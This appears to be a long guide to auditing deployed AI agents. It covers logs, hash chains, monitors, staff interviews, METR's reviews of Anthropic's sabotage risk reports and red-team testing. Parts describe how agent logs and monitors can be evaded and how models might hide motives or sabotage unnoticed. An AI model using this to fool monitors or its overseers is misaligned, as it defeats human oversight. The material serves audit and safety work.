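| Who | The agent, release 4.2, and the customer's account number | The manager who decided, and anyone who objected |
| What exactly | $640 to the card used for the order | Output filter off for all web chats |
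| Permission | Approval number and the approver's name | The rule that lets this manager suspend a filter |
| Basis | The customer's message and the agent's answer | The test results and complaints the manager had read |
| Safeguard | Limit check ran and held the payment | Staff read all chats about self-harm in the meantime |
| Result | Paid | Filter back on after three days |
| Link | Reference number shared with the approval system and the bank | Ticket number shared with the change history |

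Failures need their own log entries. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises a draft international standard on AI logging that calls for recording the error message, its severity, any retries, the fallback and the steps to recovery. Claim B covers a breakdown of the approval service, so the log has to show whether the payment system held refunds during the breakdown or let them through.

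### Is the log complete?

An auditor cannot find missing entries by reading a log more carefully. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an example in SWE-agent, a widely used *harness* (the software that runs a model as an agent and passes its requests to tools). When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It left replies out of the log in 19 of 28 runs, for this or one other reason. The entries it did save were true and gave no sign that others were missing.

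Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The auditor therefore needs a second record from someone who does not control the agent. The retailer's bank has such a record for claim B.

Suppose the bank ledger for July to September shows 1,240 customer payments above $500, and the approval log shows 1,236 approvals. At least four payments need explaining, and there could be more. If six of the approvals were for refunds that customers later withdrew, only 1,230 approvals are left for the 1,240 payments, and ten payments need explaining. The auditor therefore tries to match each payment to an approval, to find any payments that nobody approved. The auditor also looks for approvals that led to no payment, which may be harmless cancellations or invented entries. For each matched pair, the auditor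 checks that the approval came first and covered the same customer and amount.

Suppose the other 1,236 payments match and these four are left:

- An employee made the first payment by hand, without the agent, so it falls outside the claim.
- The second went to a customer who received two refunds under one approval, which listed both amounts. It meets the claim.
- For the third, the approval system lost an hour of its records during a move to a new server.
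- For the fourth, the agent's own log contains a supervisor's "yes" in the chat window, but the approval system, whose records for that day are complete, has no approval.

Zhao works through the last two problems in a constructed case about an agent that sends emails, and sorts claims into supported, contradicted and undecidable. The third payment is undecidable. Someone may have approved it, and an auditor who reported a violation would be treating a lost record as a missing approval. The auditor reports the lost hour separately, as a failure of record-keeping. The fourth payment contradicts claim B if the retailer's policy counts only approvals in the approval system, because the claim permits no failures. The auditor and the retailer should therefore agree on what counts as approval before anyone opens the logs.

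Refuting a claim of this kind is easier than supporting it. A genuine payment with no matching entry in a complete approval log is enough to refute it. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation. Zhao proves this by comparing two hypothetical quarters. In one, a person approved every large refund. In the other, the agent made a single unapproved refund and left it out of its log. The agent's log is the same for both quarters, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong for one of them. The proof assumes that any second record is accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent, though another team in the same company may keep it. An auditor still has to check that these assumptions hold.

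Even the bank ledger does not cover all of claim B. It leaves out store credit and vouchers, and a search for single payments above $500 would miss smaller ones that together break the limit. The auditor has to add up each customer's payments over every 24-hour period, and find another record for the vouchers, perhaps from the checkout system where customers spend them.

For claim A, the best second record probably belongs to the developer of the rented model. If the developer billed the retailer for 2,013,400 model requests and the retailer logged 2,009,900, 3,500 requests are missing from the retailer's log. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs and found that the copies matched their own outside record byte for byte. The retailer would have to arrange for such copies in its contract.

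### How much a second record adds

Dai and colleagues tested this approach by removing, changing or fabricating entries in agents' records. They then asked several kinds of reader whether each record had been altered. They also automatically compared the records with a ledger kept outside the harness.

| Checker | Altered records reported | Unaltered records wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading the record | 49% | 5% |
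| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the record | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people, reading the record | 37% | 10% |
| Automatic comparison with the outside ledger | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, for which Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules in advance, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The gap is still large. Gemini caught most of the alterations, but it also flagged two in five honest records. An auditor with thousands of logs could not use such a reader without checking most of its alarms by hand.

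The outside ledger recorded the messages between the harness and the model, and the programs that ran on the computer. Dai and colleagues needed both records. In one experiment, they changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the message record, so the message record also showed a pass. The program record contained the test's real exit code, a number that marks success or failure, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The retailer would face the same problem if its payment software reported a $5,000 refund to the agent as $50. The chat log and the model developer's copy would both contain the wrong figure, while only the bank would have the right one.

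These experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and nobody has yet published a similar test on customer-service logs. The method should work well for checking payments, because a payment has a definite amount and time. It would be less useful for judging whether an answer was dangerous.

### Is the log unaltered?

Even if a log was complete in August, somebody could have edited it before the auditor arrived in December. A common protection is a *hash chain*, which uses the same kind of fingerprint as the one for comparing model files. The software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for checking agents' permissions, the calculation also includes the entry's number:

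*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, entryₙ)

Here H is the function that produces the fingerprint, and *h*ₙ is the fingerprint of entry *n*. If someone changes entry 500 from $5,000 to $500, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. If they also replace the stored fingerprint, entry 501 no longer matches, because its fingerprint was computed using entry 500's old one. The auditor recomputes the chain from the start and finds the first mismatch.

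A hash chain reveals later edits to a log, but not events that the software never logged or false entries that it wrote in the first place. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness's log, then made the harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system built on hash chains, states that completeness is not one of the system's goals.

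A person who controls the whole log can also alter it without breaking the chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a system for screening AI-designed genetic sequences, explains that such a person could rewrite the log from any point and recompute every later fingerprint, or delete entries from the end. For example, deleting the last 100 entries of a valid 1,000-entry chain leaves a valid chain of 900.

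The usual remedy is to regularly give an outsider the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. If the retailer emailed both to its insurer every evening from 1 July, it could not rewrite July's entries in October without detection. It could still falsify an entry before that evening's email, which is one reason the auditor also needs the bank's records.

Auditors also ask who can delete log entries. NIST SP 800-53, a United States government catalogue of security controls, includes controls for separating duties and for protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. If the engineer who runs the retailer's support agent can also delete its log, neither control is effective.

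### Did anyone read the log and act on it?

The auditor also needs to find out whether anyone at the company looks at the log, since a log can be complete and unaltered even if nobody has. The auditor chooses a sample of alarms and checks when the filter raised each one, when a person opened it, what that person decided, and whether anything changed. Suppose the filter flagged 300 conversations in August, and staff opened 180 of them and closed most of those within ten seconds. The retailer has to explain why nobody opened the other 120. The auditor should also doubt the quick decisions, since nobody can read a conversation of 50 messages in ten seconds.

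Timestamps can raise the same doubt about approvals. If an employee approved 90 refunds in four minutes, claim B's requirement for a person's approval is met only formally. Zhao notes that an approval entry cannot show what the approver understood, and that asking a person to approve each action may encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. A person who approves a clearly limited batch may pay more attention, and an auditor can still check each payment against the batch.

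*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes a broader version of this argument. Ordinary system logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody actually carried out. For the retailer, it would help to log whether the approver opened the customer's conversation before clicking "approve". Recording this for every employee would also be close surveillance, so it needs a clear purpose and limits.

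In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents.

### Estimating the harm that a monitor missed

Companies with millions of conversations use a *monitor*, usually another AI model, to find the harmful ones. The number it finds is a minimum, because it misses some. An auditor can estimate how many it misses by planting transcripts known to be harmful among the real ones and counting how many the monitor catches.

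Suppose the auditor plants 200 transcripts in which the support agent gives self-harm instructions, and the monitor catches 160, or 80 per cent. In the same month it finds 40 real cases. If it catches real cases at the same rate, the estimated total is

40 ÷ 0.80 = 50,

so it missed about ten.

Those ten could change the verdict on claim A, which allows fewer than 1 harmful answer in 100,000 ordinary conversations. If the retailer had 4.5 million ordinary conversations that month, the limit would be 45 cases. If all the cases came from those conversations, the estimated total of 50 would exceed the limit, although the 40 known cases would not. Chance alone could move the estimate by several cases, so the auditor should report that the month probably exceeded the limit and then look for more evidence.

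For the calculation to hold, a person must have confirmed that the 40 cases were real, because false alarms would inflate the estimate. The monitor must work the same way on planted and real conversations, and throughout the month. Staff who review its alarms must not know which transcripts the auditor planted. Most importantly, the planted cases must resemble the real ones.

That last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because the auditor bases planted cases on known kinds of harm, and the real cases that matter most may be ones nobody thought of. If the monitor catches only 40 per cent of real cases, then the 40 it found came from a total of 100, and it missed 60 harmful answers. The auditor could not tell this from the 80 per cent figure.

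In experiments by Dai and colleagues, the result depended heavily on who wrote the planted cases. Their automatic comparison caught all 19 false entries they had added themselves. They then gave an AI model the rules of the comparison and asked it to write false entries that would get through. The comparison caught all 65 entries with new wording but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record, so an auditor who had planted only new wording would have reported perfect detection.

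The auditor can reduce this problem by dividing the cases into types. Suppose that 150 of the planted transcripts used plain language and 50 used slang, and that the monitor caught 145 of the first group and 15 of the second. The overall rate is still 80 per cent, but the monitor catches about 97 per cent of plain cases and only 30 per cent of those in slang. If 30 of the 40 real cases were plain and 10 were in slang, the estimate becomes

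30 ÷ 0.967 + 10 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 31 + 33 = 64.

The simple method gave 50 because the planted transcripts contained too little slang. This version still misses any type of harm the auditor did not plant. The auditor might find a new type by randomly sampling conversations that the monitor passed as harmless, but when harm is this rare, the sample would have to be very large to contain even one case.

### What European law requires

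The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider that built it and the deployer that uses it. The article specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

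Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records they hold under financial services law.

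Six months can be too short for an audit. If this minimum applied to the retailer and it deleted each entry as soon as it could, the first entries from July would be gone in early January. An auditor checking claim A in February would find part of the quarter missing, even though the retailer might have broken no rule. The buyer or insurer should therefore agree on a longer period in advance.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the retailer's logging would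 depend on its contracts and policy.

### Logging standards

Two standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. At the end of September, Zhao listed ISO/IEC 24970 as still a final draft and prEN 18229-1 as under approval.

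According to VDE's summary, the earlier international draft covers logging during routine operation, automated checks and human intervention, and leaves the format of the entries to the company. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), builds on the international one and has sections on choosing which events to log, reconsidering that choice over time, and storing and protecting the entries. Companies that adopt both will probably produce more orderly logs, but an auditor will still have to check whether those logs are enough to settle a particular claim.

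The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on rules for identifying AI agents. Its September 2026 draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. Zhao points out that these include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. The retailer could therefore meet the requirement by logging a refund without its amount, and the log would be useless for testing claim B. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, recommends recording the arguments too. Zhao also recommends that standards name a second writer, such as a payment gateway, for every type of action with serious consequences.

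### Logs and customers' privacy

The logs an auditor needs for claim A contain some of the most private things that customers write. A teenager who asks a shop's support agent about self-harm has not agreed to let strangers read the conversation, and the longer the retailer keeps it, the more people could see or steal it. The July 2026 regulation confirms that EU data-protection law applies to personal data handled under the AI Act, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where that law requires earlier deletion.

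The conflict is fairly easy to resolve for claim B because the auditor needs amounts, times, approvals and an account number, but not the conversation. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and storage time. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of its entries by default and lets the company disclose them one at a time, so the retailer could disclose the entries for the four unexplained payments and keep the rest encrypted.

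The company can also delete private content without breaking the hash chain. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the content. When the storage period ends, the system erases the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds the erasure to the chain. The auditor can still confirm that an event took place and what the system decided.

This kind of erasure has little effect on claim B, but it can make claim A impossible to check, because nobody can judge from a fingerprint whether an answer contained enough detail to act on. The retailer's staff could grade the conversations before deletion and keep only the grades, but an auditor who came later would have to trust their grading. It would be better for the auditor to draw a random sample each month, read it on the retailer's premises with names removed, and record a separate grade before the text is deleted.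 Removing names does not guarantee anonymity, though, because people sometimes identify themselves in what they write.

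## Interviews with staff

Staff know things about a system that documents and logs don't record. An approval log can show that an employee approved a refund at 16:02, but the auditor has to ask her what she looked at before approving it and what she would have done if the amount had seemed wrong.

### What an auditor can learn by asking

Interviews are often the quickest way to find out whether people follow a written procedure. The retailer's policy may require staff to read every conversation the filter flags, but a support worker may explain that on busy days the team reads only those in which the customer mentions suicide. The alarm log would show which conversations staff opened, but not how they chose them.

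Auditors also ask who can overrule a safeguard, because practice often differs from official policy. For example, the policy may let only two managers suspend the output filter. The engineer on duty in August may say that anyone with the administrator password can do it, and that a sales manager once phoned and asked her to. If the filter blocked nothing for three days that month and the governance log has no entry for those days, she may be the only person who can explain why.

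Interviews can reveal concerns that nobody wrote down. An engineer might have told her manager that the filter missed Spanish slang and heard that it could wait for the next release. She may be wrong about the filter, but once she mentions it in an interview, the auditor knows to test the filter on Spanish slang.

### Choosing people and questions

The auditor should choose interviewees by role, because a company that nominates its own staff will tend to offer senior people who know the policy well but are less involved in the daily work. For claim B, the auditor would want to interview an employee who approves refunds, whoever covers for her at weekends, the engineer who maintains the payment limit and someone who handles complaints. The auditor can use the on-call rota and the list of accounts with permission to change the filter to find such people without going through a manager. Former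 employees can also help because they have less to lose by speaking openly, although some will have a grievance and their knowledge goes out of date.

The auditor should interview each person alone. Few employees will contradict a manager sitting beside them, and two colleagues in the same interview tend to settle on one account. If the company insists on having a lawyer present, the auditor can go ahead but should note who attended and give the answers less weight.

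Questions about real cases work better than questions about policy. "Do you check refunds before approving them?" invites a yes. The auditor could instead pick a $640 refund from the bank ledger and ask the approver to open it on her own screen and go through what she did. The auditor has to pick the case, because an employee would naturally choose one that went well.

Asking several people the same factual question also helps. Even if everyone answers honestly, the head of safety might say that two managers can switch off the filter, an engineer might say five people can, and the support lead might say whoever is on call, while the permissions list shows eleven accounts. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard for auditors of companies listed in the United States, requires auditors to resolve such conflicts and consider how they affect the rest of the audit. Here the auditor would check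 whether anyone used the nine accounts the head of safety did not count during the quarter, and would rely less on what the head of safety said about other controls.

### Why answers are not enough

Under both PCAOB rules and ISA 500, asking company staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works. The American accounting industry's Center for Audit Quality warns that checking whether a reviewer signed off provides little or no evidence of whether the review worked (CAQ, 2019). The auditor needs to look at what the reviewer did to find and investigate anything unusual, and what the reviewer concluded. Staff answers are even weaker evidence when fraud is possible, because the person answering may have committed it. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement from the SEC, the American securities regulator, cites auditors who responded to a risk of fraud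 only by making inquiries as an example of poor work.

Staff can give wrong answers even when they are honest. An employee may describe a procedure as she learned it in training, not as she now performs it. She may assume that the night shift works the way hers does, or not know what the software does after she clicks a button. This is partly why spoken evidence ranks below documents.

An auditor could avoid some of these problems by sitting beside the approver while she works. But observation covers only the time the auditor is there, and the PCAOB standard warns that people may work differently when someone is watching. The approver will probably open every conversation while an auditor is sitting next to her.

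### Checking an answer about batch approvals

Suppose an approver says she handles the large refunds in batches, at noon and at four o'clock. She reads down the list, opens anything that looks odd and approves the rest together. Claim B requires a named employee to approve a payment before it is sent, but not to consider each one separately. Her account is therefore compatible with the claim, and the auditor can test her account against six records.

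| Record | What it should show if she is right | What would cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Approval times | Clusters shortly after noon and four | Approvals scattered through the day or night |
| Bank ledger | Every large refund leaves after its batch | A refund requested at 10:00 and paid at 10:02 |
| Saved contents of each batch | The same customers and amounts as the payments | An item added or changed after approval |
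| Screen-access log | Some conversations opened before the click | None opened all quarter |
| Refused refunds | A few, with reasons | None that she or the records can produce |
| Staff rota | Approvals only on days she worked | Approvals in her name while she was on holiday |

The comparison with the bank ledger matters most, because a payment that left before its approval would disprove claim B. Software can check every payment this way, so auditors don't need to sample. Approvals during her holiday would also be serious, since they suggest that colleagues share her password and that someone other than the "named employee" gave the approvals.

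The other records concern how carefully she checked the requests. The approval log for the quarter has 1,236 entries, about 13 a day, or six or seven in each batch. If she usually approved a batch within ten seconds of opening it, she could have read the amounts but not the conversations. A lack of refusals is weaker evidence of careless checking, because every request may have been reasonable. The auditor could ask her to describe the last refund she turned down and then look for it in the records.

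An auditor who wants to read some batches in full should choose them at random. Picking the ten largest is a sensible way to look for problems, but under PCAOB rules an auditor can't use results from items chosen for a particular feature to estimate how common problems are in the rest.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025, METR used written questions and staff interviews to review Anthropic's argument that its deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. The argument appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which defined sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and nine routes to such harm, including planting hidden weaknesses in code and corrupting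 the training data of later models.

Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. An outsider could test the first claim fairly well but needed Anthropic's help with the other two, which depended partly on how the company had trained the model.

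METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes three forms of non-public evidence:

- **Existing internal material.** Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below its threshold for dangerous autonomy.
- **Written answers.** Anthropic filled in a checklist and replied to follow-up questions.
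- **Spoken answers.** METR talked to key employees in calls and interviews.

The official review began on 20 August 2025, and both documents went through several drafts before publication on 28 October. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

### A checklist of assumptions

An *assurance checklist* is a list of statements that an auditor's conclusion depends on and that the company must confirm or decline to confirm. METR sent Anthropic ten and asked for a brief explanation of each answer. In substance, they were as follows:

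- Nobody had trained or modified the model in a way that would silently lower its measured ability in dangerous areas.
- It had no undisclosed features that would make it substantially more capable.
- It did not perform unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next, where it could reason unseen.
- There was no known reason to think that its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, was misleading. In particular, training had not directly penalised it for writing about deception or scheming.
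- Nobody had seen it underperform on purpose at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this.
- There was no known reason for its test results to be more misleading than such results usually are.
- METR had enough access and information to draw out roughly the best performance seen inside the company.
- The model had no abilities that depended on tools or settings withheld from METR.
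- METR could read the raw chain of thought and not just a summary.
- Anthropic had not held back anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

METR published these statements but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It had first used such a checklist a few months earlier, when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. According to *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. The public could see less of that checklist. Sato, who works at METR, wrote in an online discussion that its details and exact wording had been redacted.

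A checklist is useful because a company can leave an awkward fact out of a report without saying anything false. If a checklist includes a question about that fact, the company has to disclose it, decline to answer or make a false statement that an employee might later contradict. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the completed form, which would have given many more people the chance to notice an error.

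Several of the statements are weakly worded because they concern what Anthropic knew, and a company that has never looked for a problem can truthfully say that it knows of none. The statement about deliberate underperformance avoids this because it also covers whether the company ran monitoring that should have detected such behaviour. The other "no known reason" statements would be stronger if they also covered who looked and how.

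Answers also go out of date when the model changes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the report's questionnaire. An auditor who receives an updated questionnaire should ask which answers the company checked again and which it copied from the old one.

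### One interview

After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. If an employee's account differed from the answers, either the company had misrepresented something or the people who wrote the answers had been mistaken. Anthropic asked on its internal chat system for volunteers who knew the subject. METR could privately contact those volunteers and other employees to arrange one-on-one interviews.

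By the time of publication it had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and Anthropic's answers.

The design was good because private contact gave employees some protection and METR could approach people who had not volunteered. But its two ways of using staff knowledge interfere with each other. Once the company shares the completed form internally, the auditor will find it harder to recruit interviewees who haven't read it. The auditor could avoid this by holding the interviews before the company circulates the form.

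A single interview would probably miss a problem that only some employees knew about. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the relevant staff know that an answer is wrong and would say so. If the auditor chooses *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one in ten staff members would reveal an error when interviewed, one interview has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering it and five have about a 41 per cent chance. The auditor would need 22 interviews to reach 90 per cent, or 45 if fear keeps half of those people quiet. Choosing interviewees by role can sharply reduce the number needed. For a question about how Anthropic trained the model, two engineers who designed the training would tell the auditor more than twenty randomly chosen colleagues.

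### The correction about training pressure

The most important discovery came from a follow-up question about the checklist. METR had asked for more detail on five subjects, including training pressure on the model's chain of thought. This pressure arises when a developer rewards or penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning. The model may then learn to omit suspicious thoughts from the text but still act on them, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would detect nothing wrong.

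Anthropic at first indicated on the checklist that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. The company revised parts of its report and later published information on the subject alongside another model, Haiku 4.5. The exchange also revealed miscommunication inside Anthropic about how its training methods might affect the reasoning.

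The correction supported METR's main disagreement with the report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not easily hide bad motives, because it would have to plan the concealment without writing anything down. METR replied that the model might not need to plan. Training could have given it a habit of not writing about such motives, especially if the training had put pressure on its reasoning. METR still thought this unlikely for a model with such limited abilities.

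An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The three significant issues in the published version were the point about hidden motives, that Opus 4 might have recognised some tests as tests, and that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or training data. The drop suggests that the exchange improved the report, but it is a poor measure of how much, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic could remove an issue either by supplying evidence or by clarifying a sentence.

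### What this process could and could not have caught

Follow-up questions can expose an answer that someone gave carelessly or without asking the right colleague. They exposed such an answer about training pressure, but this required Anthropic to investigate its own work and report an unwelcome result. A company that wanted to deceive its reviewer could have repeated the first answer. METR could not independently check that answer, nor could it directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of their four assurance levels.

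Interviews could not have revealed what nobody at Anthropic knew. If the company's tests had missed a tendency in Opus 4, every employee could have answered honestly and been wrong. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, since a company's claim that it found nothing concerning is more convincing if it has kept a record of what it looked at.

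METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, gives another example of how questions can change reviewers' assessments. The reviewers were concerned that training might have rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic sent further results from an automated scan of its training tasks and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them. Staff had done a basic check of that 4 per cent and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

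Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In private correspondence, it told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. Its answer made the reviewers slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

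Outsiders had less contact than this in some later reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on a high level of access to the company.

### Why staff may not tell the auditor

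Staff who volunteer for interviews differ from their colleagues, as some come forward because they are proud of the work and others because they are unhappy with it. People who are too busy or too nervous to reply may know the most. An auditor can use an open call to find people they would not have thought to interview, but should choose most interviewees by role and record who declined.

Even employees who are not afraid may give answers that favour the company, because they believe in its mission, own its shares or want to protect a colleague who made a mistake. Specific questions help because it is easier to say "our process is good" than to invent what happened to a particular refund. The auditor should also avoid leading questions, which can push people towards the answer the company wants.

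If the company has coached its staff, several people may use the same unusual phrases, or know the policy thoroughly but struggle to describe a recent case. The auditor can give short notice of interviews, change the order of the questions and ask for a demonstration. Some preparation is legitimate, since an employee who has looked up the dates will give a more accurate account.

Fear of retaliation is harder to deal with, because an auditor can't protect anyone's job. Leaving out names may not be enough. If the retailer has only one weekend approver, a report that quotes "a weekend approver" identifies her. It is safer to use her account to find a record and cite that record instead. The auditor should also interview enough people that the company can't easily trace a lead to one of them, and give each person a way to get in touch later.

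### Whistleblower reports as evidence

Some employees will have raised a concern before the auditor arrives. In financial audits, the PCAOB rules on assessing risk already require American auditors to ask a company's audit committee whether it knows of tips or complaints about financial reporting, including any from an internal whistleblower programme, and how it responded.

In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether there had been any whistleblowing about Anthropic's risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety framework related to sabotage risks or safeguards. This answer may be narrower than the question, because an employee could complain that a document was misleading without alleging a breach of the framework, and it isn't clear that Anthropic would have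 counted such a complaint.

If a company says it has received no staff reports of problems, that is weak evidence that staff had no concerns, since they may not have known about the reporting channel or trusted it. The auditor can ask interviewees how they would report a problem, and can submit a test report to see whether anyone responds. If an outside firm runs the hotline, its count of reports should match the company's. Where there are reports, the auditor reads the files to see who investigated, how long it took and whether anything changed. The auditor also needs to check the complaints themselves, since the people who made them may have misunderstood.

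Legal protection has improved for some AI workers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act.

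These laws do not remove the risk to staff of speaking to an auditor. The Californian act protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to a private auditor. It also does not cover the retailer, which trains no models of its own. The insurer could therefore ask for the audit contract to ban retaliation and to give staff written permission to discuss their work with the auditor despite any confidentiality agreement. The retailer should send that permission to every employee, so that interviewees don't have to ask a manager for it.

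## Tests run by outsiders

An auditor can learn from records and interviews how a safeguard should work and how staff use it, but someone has to try to get past it to find out whether it stops a determined customer. Suppose the insurer hires an outside firm, with three testers and two weeks, to test the retailer's support agent. The firm is mainly testing claim A, that the agent gives out self-harm methods in fewer than 1 in 200 deliberate attacks. The testers have to justify each choice they make because there is still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as the journalist Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026.

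### Who might attack, and how hard

The testers begin with a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker knows and can do. A distressed teenager may rephrase a question three or four times and then give up. Someone who breaks chatbots for fun may spend a weekend on it and post a working method online, where the teenager can use it too. The testers imitate both and report the results separately. For claim B they would add a fraudster, who will come back every day as long as the agent keeps paying.

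A red team of three people working for two weeks can't match the combined effort of every customer who might try to get past the safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes compensating for this by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a filter set to block less. It also proposes keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, because builders are likely to overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they overlooked in design.

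*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says testers should have at least the access and information that an unskilled attacker would have, including any bypass already posted online. They may also pick the easiest requests from the test set, although a real attacker would need particular answers in a particular order. This makes the test harder on the safeguards than a real attack would be, at least when the attacker is no more skilled than the testers. A good result is therefore more convincing, but a bad one may exaggerate the danger, so the testers should list their advantages in their report.

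### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

The retailer and the testers need to write down what counts as a failure before the first attack, because afterwards each has a reason to prefer a different definition. For example, in 2026 a hacker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of having obtained useful information on explosives, chemistry and other sensitive subjects from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In Anthropic's view, a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. Outsiders could not settle the dispute from the screenshots because the two sides had never agreed on a test.

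Anthropic has since published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers (AI filters that accompany the model) are and are not meant to prevent, along with a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. Quartz (2026) names its four measures: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, some of which sell AI models themselves, so an auditor should check whether it rates any serious failure as minor. But a scale is more informative than a count, in which a vague hint and a complete set of instructions would carry the same weight.

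The written criteria for claim A have to cover cases that are hard to classify. The agent might name a method but leave out the details that make it usable. It might refuse in its first sentence and answer in its fifth, or the filter might cut off an answer after the customer has read half of it. The testers also have to define what counts as one attack. If a tester starts 30 conversations with small variations on one idea and the last one works, the result could be counted as one failure in 30 attacks or one failure in one attack.

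### Getting the system that customers use

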